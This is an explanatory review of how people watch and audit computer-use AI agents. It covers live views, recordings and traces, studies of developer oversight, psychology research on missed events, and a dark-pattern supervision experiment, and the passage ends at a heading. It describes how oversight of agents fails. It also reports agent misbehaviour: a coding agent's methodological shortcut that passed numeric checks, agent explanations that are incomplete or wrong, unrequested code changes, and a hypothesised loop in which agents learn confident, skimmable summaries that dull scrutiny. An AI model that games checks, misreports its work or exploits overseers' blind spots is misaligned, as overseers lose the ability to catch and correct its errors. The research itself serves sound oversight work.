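# Interfaces for watching and reviewing what AI agents do on screen

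## What an overseer sees: live views, recordings and traces

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its screen interface by clicking, typing and scrolling in a browser or on a desktop. People who give such an agent a task usually remain responsible for the result, so vendors give them ways to check its work. An overseer is the person who checks the work and can stop, correct or reject what the agent has done. Only a few small studies, from 2025 and 2026, have directly tested how people view an agent's work on screen. Designers otherwise have to borrow from research on monitoring displays, visual search and instructional video, where participants did different tasks.

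### One ticket, seen three ways

In an invented example, a woman asks an agent to buy one adult ticket to a museum for 11:00 on Saturday 14 November 2026. The agent opens the museum's site, dismisses the cookie notice, picks the date in a calendar, picks the time, fills in her name and e-mail address and pays with a stored card. The run takes about three minutes and 25 actions.

If she watches while this happens, she has a live view, which streams the agent's screen. The screen stays still for long stretches while the model computes its next step, and then several things change within a second. If she looks afterwards, she may have a recording, either a video or a series of screenshots in order. She can pause and rewind it, but the museum has already taken her payment by then. She may also have a trace, a stored record of the run that contains the agent's actions and stated reasons, along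 with screenshots and summaries. One entry might pair a left click at a certain point with the reason "select 14 November". Some research interfaces, such as Microsoft's Magentic-UI, show the live view and the agent's step-by-step account side by side.

Now suppose that after the agent receives its screenshot of the calendar, but before it clicks, a notice about holiday opening hours loads at the top of the page and pushes everything down by one calendar row. The click lands where the agent aimed it, but the cell at that spot is now Saturday 7 November. The site accepts the date, the payment goes through, and the confirmation page shows one adult ticket for a Saturday at 11:00.

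This is a silent error, a mistake that triggers no warning and leaves a plausible result. In the live view, the 7 turns dark for perhaps a second before the next page loads. An overseer can see this in the recording by pausing at that moment. The trace is misleading because the stated reason is "select 14 November", and the screenshot from just before the click is consistent with it. The wrong date appears only in the next screenshot and on the confirmation page, so an overseer who reads only the reasons and the final summary will approve the purchase.

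Two rates measure how well she does this. Suppose she reviews 100 such runs, of which 20 contain a real problem. If she catches 15 of the 20, her hit rate, the share of real problems she catches, is 75%. If she also rejects 8 of the 80 sound runs, her false-alarm rate, the share of sound steps or results she wrongly flags or rejects, is 10%. The same two rates apply to an automatic detector. Neither is very useful alone, since someone who rejects every run has a perfect hit rate but also rejects all the sound runs. Both rates can also differ considerably depending on whether they are counted by step or by whole run, even for the same person on the same day.

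### From screenshot to replay

An overseer can later review only what the software stores while the agent works. Software around the AI model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which returns an action with coordinates, such as a left click 612 pixels from the left edge and 438 from the top. The software carries out the click, takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats. Meanwhile, a recorder captures the screen, and a log stores each action's type, coordinates, start and end times, and cursor path.

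To replay the run with the clicks marked, a program has to line up the frames with the log. If the capture starts at 14:02:00.0 and runs at 30 frames a second, a click logged at 14:02:31.2 belongs on frame 936. If editing removed 20 seconds of waiting before the click, the click belongs on frame 336 instead. If the video is half the width and height of the original screen, the program also has to halve the click's coordinates. An error in any of these calculations puts the mark at the wrong moment or on the wrong cell, but doesn't stop the video from playing normally.

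Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* describes a commercial version of this process. Warp makes tools for software developers, and its agents operate a desktop inside a sandbox, an isolated machine in the cloud, mostly to show that a change to a program works. When the agent stops, Warp's software cuts the stretches in which the agent was planning, waiting for the network or idle, and keeps the rest at normal speed. It then adds visual cues to the video to direct the viewer's attention. Clicks get a ripple, drags leave a trail, scrolling gets a label with its direction, and keyboard shortcuts appear by name. The overlay marks typing only with the label "typing…", so that it does not reveal anything sensitive. The finished video goes on the page for the run and, if the agent has opened a pull request, on the page where programmers review the proposed change.

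Warp describes such a video as "concrete proof of the result". That is fair for one of its main uses, reproducing a bug, because the video shows whether the window regains focus. The museum ticket is a harder case, because a video of the payment proves only that the agent bought something.

Warp writes that its software tracks "each successful interaction", including its start and end, the actions in it and the movement of the cursor, but mentions no mark for failed ones. The software may log failures somewhere, but a viewer has no stated reason to expect them in the video. This matters for review because an overseer would want to know if an agent pressed an unresponsive "Continue" button four times and then reached the payment page by another route. If the software also uses its list of successful interactions to decide which footage to keep, as the description suggests, the four failed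 presses could be cut along with the idle time. "Successful" presumably means only that the software managed to carry out the click. By that definition, the mistaken click on 7 November succeeded, and it gets the same ripple as a correct one.

Warp stops recording at 10 minutes or one gibibyte, so the end of a long run can be missing. If someone cancels the conversation during a recording, Warp discards the video. An overseer who cancels because she spots a wrong date therefore loses the footage of a run she had reason to study. In a July 2026 version of the page, Warp also described the trimming and marking as "best-effort" and said that if either step failed, the viewer got the raw capture without annotations. The current version no longer includes that note.

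### Watching live, and taking over

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a service called Browser Run, which runs browsers in the cloud for scripts and agents to operate. Its *Live View* feature lets a person open a link and watch the remote browser as it works. The link has three modes: one shows a single page, another shows the whole browser with its tabs, and the third adds developer tools for inspecting the page's elements and error messages. The mode determines what an overseer can catch. Someone following a ticket purchase in single-page mode, for example, will not see the agent open a second tab.

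By default, the viewer can also click and type in the remote browser. Cloudflare also offers a read-only link, but it restricts only the person who opens it, and the script keeps full control of the session. A read-only viewer who sees the agent pick the wrong Saturday has to stop it some other way.

Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes a more formal route for planned interventions. When the script reaches a step that requires a person, it creates a live-view link, sends written instructions and waits. The person opens the link, follows the instructions and selects "Done" or "Failed". The script receives that answer and continues. It can set a time limit of up to 30 minutes, after which it stops waiting. Cloudflare dates this structured handoff to 28 July 2026. According to Cloudflare, under the April 2026 arrangement the script had to detect that the person had finished, for example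 by checking the page for a change.

Shopping is one of the intended uses. At the launch in April, Cloudflare (2026) demonstrated an agent that searched Amazon, selected a product and asked for human help when the purchase required authentication. The handoff documentation includes a sample instruction for the operator to review the items in a cart before checkout. This is similar to the museum case and is an example of an approval request, in which the agent pauses until the overseer allows or refuses an action.

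A handoff happens where the script's author expected trouble, or when the agent detects that it is stuck. The click on 7 November meets neither condition, so it doesn't trigger a handoff. If the author did add a check before payment, the overseer sees a Saturday ticket in the basket and has to notice that it is for the wrong Saturday.

Warp's and Cloudflare's pages are good evidence of what vendors now ship. They include no hit rates or false-alarm rates, so they don't show that these features help overseers catch more errors.

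### What capture loses

Some events never reach the overseer at all, however carefully she looks.

The most basic thing a recording can lose is whatever happens between screenshots. In the museum run, the agent saw the calendar as it was before the notice loaded. If the recording consists of the same screenshots the agent received, the overseer doesn't see the notice load either. The calendar is in one place in one picture and a row lower in the next, with the click somewhere in between. Continuous video shows the notice sliding in. But the notice arrived while the agent was working out its next action, and Warp's software cuts that kind of gap, so the calendar may still appear to jump in the trimmed version.

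Screenshots and video also miss any part of a page that the agent doesn't scroll to. Suppose the museum's checkout page has a pre-ticked box for a €5 donation further down than the agent scrolled, while the "Pay" button stays fixed at the bottom of the window. The box won't appear in the screenshots or the video, though the overseer might notice that the total is €5 too high if she remembers the price.

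A recording of the page's structure could help here. Cloudflare's *Session recording* describes software that stores changes to the page's elements, along with mouse and keyboard events and page navigation, and a player that rebuilds the session from this data. Because the recording stores elements rather than pixels, it should include the donation box even though the box was never in view. Cloudflare also lets users retrieve the network requests that each tab made.

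Cloudflare lists several gaps in this method. The replay omits 3D graphics, video and audio playback, and anything the page draws on a canvas, a blank area that a program paints directly. Some museums and theatres draw their seat maps this way. It also omits frames loaded from other sites, which often contain payment forms. By default it masks the contents of every input field, which protects card numbers but would also hide a mistyped e-mail address that sent a ticket to the wrong person. Each tab replays separately, so an overseer has to work out the order of events across tabs. The replay is available only if someone turned on recording when the session started, and Cloudflare deletes it after 30 days.

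Some actions involve no visible click. Warp's *Computer Use for agents* notes that an agent can drive its browser visually or with scripted commands in Playwright, a tool for operating browsers from code. A script can fill in and submit a form without moving the cursor to the button. Cloudflare (2026) supports an experimental standard, WebMCP, through which a website offers its functions to agents as callable tools. A museum could offer a booking tool that takes a date, a time and a number of visitors. The agent would make one call, and the overseer's video might show a motionless home page throughout. Some of these tools pause for the user's confirmation before a sensitive action. For the rest, the evidence is in the trace and the network log, if anyone stored them, rather than on the screen.

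### Before, during and after the run

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, divides oversight by when it happens. Steering comes before the run, when the user sets limits and gives guidance, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted sites or a plan to follow. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent as it works and stepping in. Post-hoc auditing means reconstructing afterwards what the agent did and whether it did it properly. Overseers use the live view for monitoring, and recordings and traces for auditing.

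The evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex handle ordinary analysis tasks. These agents mostly work through files and commands, so the evidence is indirect for agents that work by clicking on a screen. The team ran the agents under fixed conditions and then examined outputs, traces, logs and failures, rather than watching continuously.

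In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory normally averages the data for each fly and then averages across flies. The agent instead used a single fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the final numbers fell within the tolerance and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the result. The project's lead researcher described it as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

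This silent error is harder to catch than the one with the museum ticket, which at least has the wrong date printed on it. The fly result contained nothing wrong to find, so checking the output would not have exposed the error.

The same researcher monitored the agent's work with a simple plot of a walking fly's left and right leg tips. The legs alternate, so the two lines should swing in opposite directions, and if they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. Passi and Singh present this as a model of good monitoring, a small signal that ties the agent's work to the thing under study. They are probably right that it works better than a scrolling log. But a signal like this can reveal only errors that change it, and they also describe an error that the plot misses. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can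 shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the legs still alternate on the plot, but each label is on the wrong frame.

Steering the agent was also difficult, which the team discussed as a tradeoff between minimal and maximal prompts. A short prompt leaves the agent to fill in the method, perhaps badly, while a long one can contain so much of the method that the scientist has already done the work. In the museum case, a longer instruction ("no extras, stop if the total is above €18") would have dealt with the donation. It would not have fixed the calendar problem, which the agent's instructions didn't cause.

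Agent logs can be so long that they are hard to audit. In a study cited by Passi and Singh, the five cooperating agents of Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a raw log of 7,230 words. Reading only the agent's own explanation is also risky. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, as the entry "select 14 November" was.

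All of this comes from vignettes of one team whose job is to test agents, so its members check more closely than most users would. The cases show that such errors happen, but measuring how often they happen and how often people miss them would take a different kind of study.

### What developers report doing

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use agents at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each, and covered what the developers do before, during and after an agent's run. As in the laboratory, the agents wrote code. All but one of the developers used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, who had trouble recruiting elsewhere because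 developers at other firms were wary of talking about their work.

The developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, drafting a plan together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing after the fact. The first two belong to steering. The close match with the Data & Society scheme is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Passi co-wrote both works and the researchers say their questions about before, during and after helped shape the categories.

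Developers discussed review after the fact more than any other form of oversight, and they had found ways to do it with less effort. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did. They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They skimmed outputs, reasons and summaries for anything odd. When they did not know the technology, they trusted the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Trusting the plan or skimming for anything odd would miss the wrong date on the museum ticket, because the plan was right and the summary reads well.

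Some developers checked agents' work more carefully than others. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know what the code did. Another was content to let an agent run freely on prototypes. Several complained that they had to reread everything after each round of fixes, because the agent might have changed something nobody had asked it to touch.

Participants rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did only glanced at it. They usually noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long or a conversation with too many turns. Stepping in didn't always help. One developer found that an agent would not recover after a correction, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started over.

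Dhanorkar and colleagues collected what developers said about their work but did not test how many errors the developers missed, so it is unclear whether the shortcuts are reckless or a reasonable use of time. The researchers suspect that participants seldom watched because they had split the work into small, quick tasks with results that were easy to check at the end. Developers who hand over longer jobs may have more reason to watch, and the researchers suggest studying such jobs in future work.

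## Why people miss events on a screen they are watching

Watching an agent through a longer job helps only if the overseer notices what goes wrong. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people miss things on screens they are looking straight at, and have found at least five separate causes. Their participants watched clock hands, medical scans and arrays of household objects. None supervised a modern AI agent, so the evidence is indirect, and how well it applies depends on how much supervising an agent resembles the tasks in the experiments.

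### A long watch

In 1948, Norman Mackworth reported on a laboratory stand-in for a radar display, which he had built after a request from the Royal Air Force. A pointer moved round a clock face in regular steps, and the watcher had to report occasional double steps. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, compares detection rates over time from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. The rate fell from about 85% to about 75% in one group, and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two.

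Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference. A half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline.

Researchers still disagree about why hit rates decline. They usually use signal detection theory, which separates two possible causes. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the watcher can tell a signal from everything else. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the watcher needs before reporting a signal. A stricter criterion reduces both hits and false alarms without changing sensitivity. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies supported a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that false alarms in many of these tasks are already so rare that they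 can hardly fall further, so a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity in the calculation. Another possible explanation is that the watcher spends part of the session looking away or thinking about something else. When one team reanalysed a large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, the evidence pointed to lapses rather than lost sensitivity.

Watching a long run live resembles the clock test in that signals are rare and brief. For example, a calendar cell turns dark for a second when the museum agent clicks 7 November. The pace is different, though, because the agent acts only about once every seven seconds. According to an influential analysis from the 1970s, watchers lose sensitivity only when events arrive at least every 2.5 seconds and they have to compare each one with a remembered standard. Researchers later found exceptions, but by that analysis a tired overseer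 could still recognise the wrong date if she looked at it. She would be less likely to look or to speak up. The museum run also takes only three minutes, whereas Mackworth's watchers declined within half an hour, so the problem should mostly affect people who supervise long runs or many short ones in a row.

Recordings differ from the tasks in vigilance studies because a reviewer can pause them. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when the signal stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly contrasts the fleeting signals of vigilance studies with the scans in medical screening, which stay up until the reader moves on. A paused recording is like the scan, but the reviewer has to pause it at the right moment, and until then she is watching fleeting signals.

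### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

The finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare has held up well. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate fell from 58% to 40% as prevalence, the share of displays that contain a target, fell from 50% to 10%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists similar results for mammograms, driving hazards and moving displays. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening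 game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This is a problem for people overseeing agents, because they may encounter errors fairly often while any particular kind, such as a pre-ticked donation, remains very rare.

The main dispute is whether searchers fail to see rare targets or become too ready to answer "nothing there". In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to search for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit over 1,400 trials. Half of them could press a key during the next trial to reverse their last answer. These are the shares of tools they missed:

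| Displays with a tool | No correction key | Correction key, before corrections | Correction key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When the tools were rarest, corrections reduced misses from 27% to 10%. People had evidently noticed many of the tools but pressed "absent" out of habit.

The group without the key shows the same thing in another way. Its members gave false alarms on 0.70% of the empty displays in the 50% block and on 0.06% in the 2% block. Their d′ is the z-score (position on a normal curve) of the hit rate minus that of the false-alarm rate, and it is about 3.7 in both blocks. The criterion is half the sum of the two z-scores with its sign reversed, and it rises from about 0.6 in the 50% block to 1.4 in the 2% block. So the searchers could tell tools from toys equally well in both blocks, but wanted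 much more evidence in the 2% block before they said yes. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and each d′ rests on only six or seven false alarms in total.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger body of data, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers required more evidence before reporting one, and their criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report bigger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Some individual studies do find a loss of sensitivity, including *Influence of being videotaped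 on the prevalence effect during visual search*, but the loss there was tiny compared with the change in criterion. The same paper notes that the benefit of a correction key depends on how hard the search is, so not every missed target is caused by pressing the wrong key.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people at 10% or 50% prevalence and, as their title indicates, attributed most misses to mind wandering. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people whose minds are wandering also report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms.

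How much of this applies to an overseer depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift is larger when searchers learn after every trial whether they were right. An overseer seldom learns this so quickly, and never learns of some silent errors, so laboratory figures may overstate her problem. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count borderline cases as targets when real ones become scarce. By analogy, the overseer of a very reliable agent might begin to reject harmless steps. Studies of road hazards and blood cells suggest that without feedback the usual bias disappears but does not reverse. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found the full effect, perhaps because they told people in advance how rare the tools would be.

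Speed probably matters too. Fleck and Mitroff's searchers answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. One large study of radiologists found that prevalence had no significant effect on their accuracy, although *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites other studies in which it did affect trained radiologists and security officers. Someone clicking through a stream of approval requests works more like the fast searchers, while someone reviewing one recording at her own pace is closer to the radiologist. Rewinding also gives her a version of the correction key, as long as the payment can still be reversed.

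Managers could also raise the prevalence of errors by planting known ones. Wolfe and colleagues had some success with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback, which left searchers more willing to report targets afterwards. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting targets, called catch trials, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### Things nobody was looking for

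An overseer may also miss something obvious because she is looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known medical example, an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe in which 24 radiologists searched five sets of CT images for lung nodules. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked directly at it. All 25 participants without medical training also missed it.

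Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules on a series of scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three missed the mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. This is a more useful test of professional competence than whether radiologists notice a gorilla, because both findings matter to a patient and finding gorillas isn't part of a radiologist's job.

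Hults and colleagues count a miss as inattentional blindness only if the object was wholly unexpected and people could do their main task without detecting it. By that standard, missing the wrong Saturday on the museum ticket doesn't qualify, because the overseer is supposed to check the date. Missing the €5 donation might qualify if she has never come across one, and so might missing a second tab that opens while she follows the cursor. Unlike Drew's radiologists, she is usually looking for trouble in general. That should help her somewhat, though radiologists are also meant to report incidental findings, and most of those in Williams's study missed the mass.

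People miss more when they have more to do, at least away from the centre of their attention. In an experiment by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, 73 surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation. Of those who only watched, 47% noticed a stray swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 8% of those who also had to count the movements of two instruments. About 90% of each group noticed a suture in the middle. Watching a video is fairly close to what an overseer does, and following an agent's cursor while reading its log may be about as demanding as the counting task. Researchers have reported that people watching the browser agent Operator had a related problem called attentional tunnelling, in which attention narrows to one part of the display.

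Graphics laid over the picture may also make people miss events. Dixon and colleagues gave some surgeons and trainees a camera view with the outlines of internal structures drawn on it. These participants steered the camera more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either of two unexpected problems, compared with 12 of 17 who used the plain view. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no such effect when people only watched a video, so the extra work of handling the equipment may explain part of the difference.

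Experience does not reliably prevent people from missing things. During a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. But Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They interpret this as a by-product of skill, because experts filter out what is irrelevant to the match. This filtering is fine for fingerprints, but an overseer skilled at checking dates might filter out the donation box in the same way.

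### Changes across a gap

Movement normally draws the eye, so a change is easy to see while it happens. If a brief interruption hides the movement, people can overlook even a large change. This is called change blindness. In experiments published by Rensink, O'Regan and Clark in 1997, a photograph alternated with an altered copy, with a short blank between them. Observers often needed many alternations to find a change that they spotted almost at once without the blank.

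A recording made of separate screenshots has such a gap between each picture and the next. The viewer has to compare each picture with her memory of the previous one to notice that the museum's calendar has moved down a row. Page loads cause the same difficulty in a live view, because so much changes at once that no single movement stands out.

An overseer can put two screenshots side by side or flip between them without a blank, which makes changes easier to spot than they were for Rensink's observers. But her task is harder in another way, because she doesn't know whether there is anything to find, while the observers knew that something was changing and kept searching until they found it. Most of what changes between two screenshots is also supposed to change.

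### Automation that usually works

People sometimes miss an error because they have stopped checking, which human-factors researchers call automation complacency. In the standard experiment, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, participants in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. They had to step in when the system missed one. Participants caught fewer of these failures when the system's reliability was constant, whether high or low, than when it varied. The problem largely went away when monitoring was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the wider literature similarly found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It also found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and doesn't go away with simple practice.

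This matches how people use agents. They hand a ticket purchase to an agent so they can do something else, and once it has bought 30 tickets correctly, they have little reason to open the recording of the 31st purchase. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents.

The comparison with the cockpit is limited because faults there were easier to see. The participants had gauges that showed a fault to anyone who glanced at them. If an agent picks the wrong Saturday, the date looks as plausible as the right one, so an overseer who checks may still miss the error. A low hit rate alone therefore can't show whether she looked.

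Skipping checks can also be sensible. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of 100 and each recording takes three minutes to watch, even a perfect reviewer has to watch five hours of recordings to catch that mistake. That is worthwhile if the agent is making large bank transfers, but not if it is buying museum tickets. Calling a reviewer complacent requires knowing how much checking the task deserved, which experimenters can determine more easily in a simulated cockpit than anyone can in an office.

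### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

The causes so far arise during a watch or a review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI systems erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. It starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare occasion when she has to take over.

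The paper applies this to agents in several steps. People who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence or doubt what they see, so their skill and judgement weaken. As they intervene less, they also lose track of what the system is doing. They then start to approve work because it reads well. If developers train the next version on those approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weaken scrutiny further. The paper calls this last step a potential feedback loop and gives no case in which it has demonstrably happened to a deployed agent. It does cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that validated them more often, so the mechanism is plausible.

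The paper's slogan, "Oversight degrades the overseer", overstates the evidence for its central claim. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Much of the research it cites is about people who did a task with AI help, rather than people who checked an agent's work. In one cited study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but this does not show that they became worse at finding mistakes. Other support comes from developers who describe supervising coding agents as dull, which is good evidence that they were bored but not that their oversight got worse.

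The paper also relies on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi. But the researchers spoke to the developers only once, so the interviews can't show whether long use of agents weakened the developers' judgement or busy programmers had always taken shortcuts.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise over many steps. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first point shows that overseeing an agent is hard, but people could still get better at it. To show a decline, researchers would have to follow the same overseers over time. They could plant the same kinds of error in the overseers' work at the start and again after six months, and compare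 the overseers with colleagues who had kept doing the task by hand.

Such a study should also test people again after a rest. Mackworth's watchers recovered after half an hour away from the clock, but a lost skill is unlikely to return that fast. The difference matters because the paper recommends breaks and rotation for tired overseers, and regular practice without AI for those whose expertise is fading. Which problem an organisation has probably depends on the work. People are unlikely to forget how to read a date on a museum ticket, but a biologist who hasn't analysed fly movements herself for two years might well stop noticing that an agent used only one fly.

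## Watching an agent in a split-screen view

Experiments with clock hands and chest scans can only suggest how well people will watch an agent. A 2025 experiment came closer to the real task. In it, 22 people supervised recorded runs of Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released that January. They saw the agent's text in one panel and its browser in another, a layout that several rival products shared. The experiment provides direct evidence about people overseeing an agent, but the group was small and OpenAI has since withdrawn the product.

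### Two panels to match

When Operator came out, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that it closely resembled Anthropic's earlier demonstration of Claude Computer Use. Both had a chat panel on the left and the screen the agent was operating on the right. Similar layouts are still in use. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, a 2026 help page, describes a browser that users open from within a chat so that they and ChatGPT can see the same page.

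OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says that a user could take over the browser from this view at any point, and that OpenAI trained Operator to ask her before significant steps such as submitting an order. On sensitive sites, such as e-mail and financial services, a "watch mode" required her to supervise closely. In ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator, this mode paused the agent when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Detecting inactivity can show whether someone is at the computer, but not which panel she is looking at.

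A viewer needs both panels of a split-screen view to follow what an agent is doing. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) reviews products including Operator and Claude Computer Use and lists what an interface can show about a step: where on the page it happens, what the action is, why the agent chose it and what the agent will do next. The browser panel shows where the action happens, and the text panel shows as much of the rest as the vendor chooses to reveal. The viewer has to combine the two while both keep changing.

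In the museum run, the text panel might add the line "Select 14 November". The overseer has about a second to read it, find the calendar in the browser and see that the cell that has just turned dark is the 7, before the next page loads. If she watches the browser first, she sees the 7 turn dark in time but has to remember which date she asked for. She can scroll back through the text, but the browser shows only its current state, so an overseer who falls behind will probably rely on the text, which is misleading in this case. A participant in another study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), similarly found it hard to go back after missing something.

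### The Operator experiment

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a human supervisor protects an agent from dark patterns, which are designs that push or trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, the sign-up form for a content creator's store might include a pre-ticked box that lets the site share the subscriber's personal information for advertising. Unless she notices the box and unticks it, she consents when she confirms the form. The subscription works either way, so she gets no sign that she missed the box.

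The researchers built 16 websites in the style of Amazon, Instagram and YouTube, each with one task and one dark pattern. In the first phase, six agents attempted the tasks without a supervisor. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the patterns and stopping to ask the user for confirmation on the other five. They chose it for the second phase so that supervisors would not just be correcting an obviously weak agent.

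The 22 people in the second phase were 31 years old on average and took part by video call for about an hour. Each did eight tasks alone, with made-up personal details, and supervised Operator on the other eight. The researchers varied the order of tasks and conditions to even out the effects of practice and fatigue. In the supervised tasks, participants watched prerecorded video of Operator at work, so they avoided the long waits and all judged the same behaviour. Pausing the video stood for a confirmation request, letting it play on meant approval, and skipping meant disagreement. After each task, participants answered a questionnaire and explained their decisions in an interview.

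The supervisors were watching videos, so they could object to a run but not correct it. A user of the real Operator could take over the browser, untick the box and hand control back.

The table shows the share of people who avoided each pattern, next to what Operator did by itself in the first phase.

| Dark pattern | Operator by itself | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults: pre-ticked consent to advertising | Stopped to ask | 33.3% | 80.0% |
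| Trick question: consent box worded with several negatives | Stopped to ask | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure: subscribing requires sharing personal data | Stopped to ask | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration: no commenting without an account | Stopped to ask | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information: data-sharing clause deep in the terms | Stopped to ask | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Bait and switch: advertisements that look like search results | Avoided | 70.0% | 91.7% |
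| Hiding information: extra item slipped into the cart | Avoided | 70.0% | 100% |
| Visual emphasis on the premium plan | Avoided | 90.9% | 100% |
| Emotional wording in a product description | Avoided | 83.3% | 100% |
| Nagging: repeated requests for the user's location | Avoided | 83.3% | 100% |
| Scarcity: "Only 2 items left in stock" | Avoided | 90.9% | 100% |
| Social proof: "300+ bought in past month" | Avoided | 100% | 90.9% |
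| Extra steps before cancelling a membership | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Choice overload: a crowded settings menu | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Urgency: a countdown timer | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Shaming: a guilt-inducing "yes" button | Avoided | 100% | 100% |

The simple average of the rates at which people avoided dark patterns rises from 72% when they worked alone to 85% when they supervised an agent. Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks when supervising, but their table shows an improvement in only ten. The rate stayed at 100% in four tasks and fell in two. Tran's university news article about the study, *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, wrongly says that people fell for the patterns more often when supervising.

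Each percentage is based on about 11 people. The figures for the pre-ticked box are consistent with 4 of 12 people alone and 8 of 10 supervising. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for those counts. If supervision made no difference, a gap that large would turn up about once in 25 comparisons, and the table contains 16. The trick question goes from 5 of 11 people to 9 of 11, with a p-value of about 0.18. The drop for forced registration, from 4 of 10 to 3 of 12, could easily be chance, and the drop for social proof is a single person. The overall improvement is more believable than the result in any one row, but it doesn't show who caused it.

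### How much did the supervisors add?

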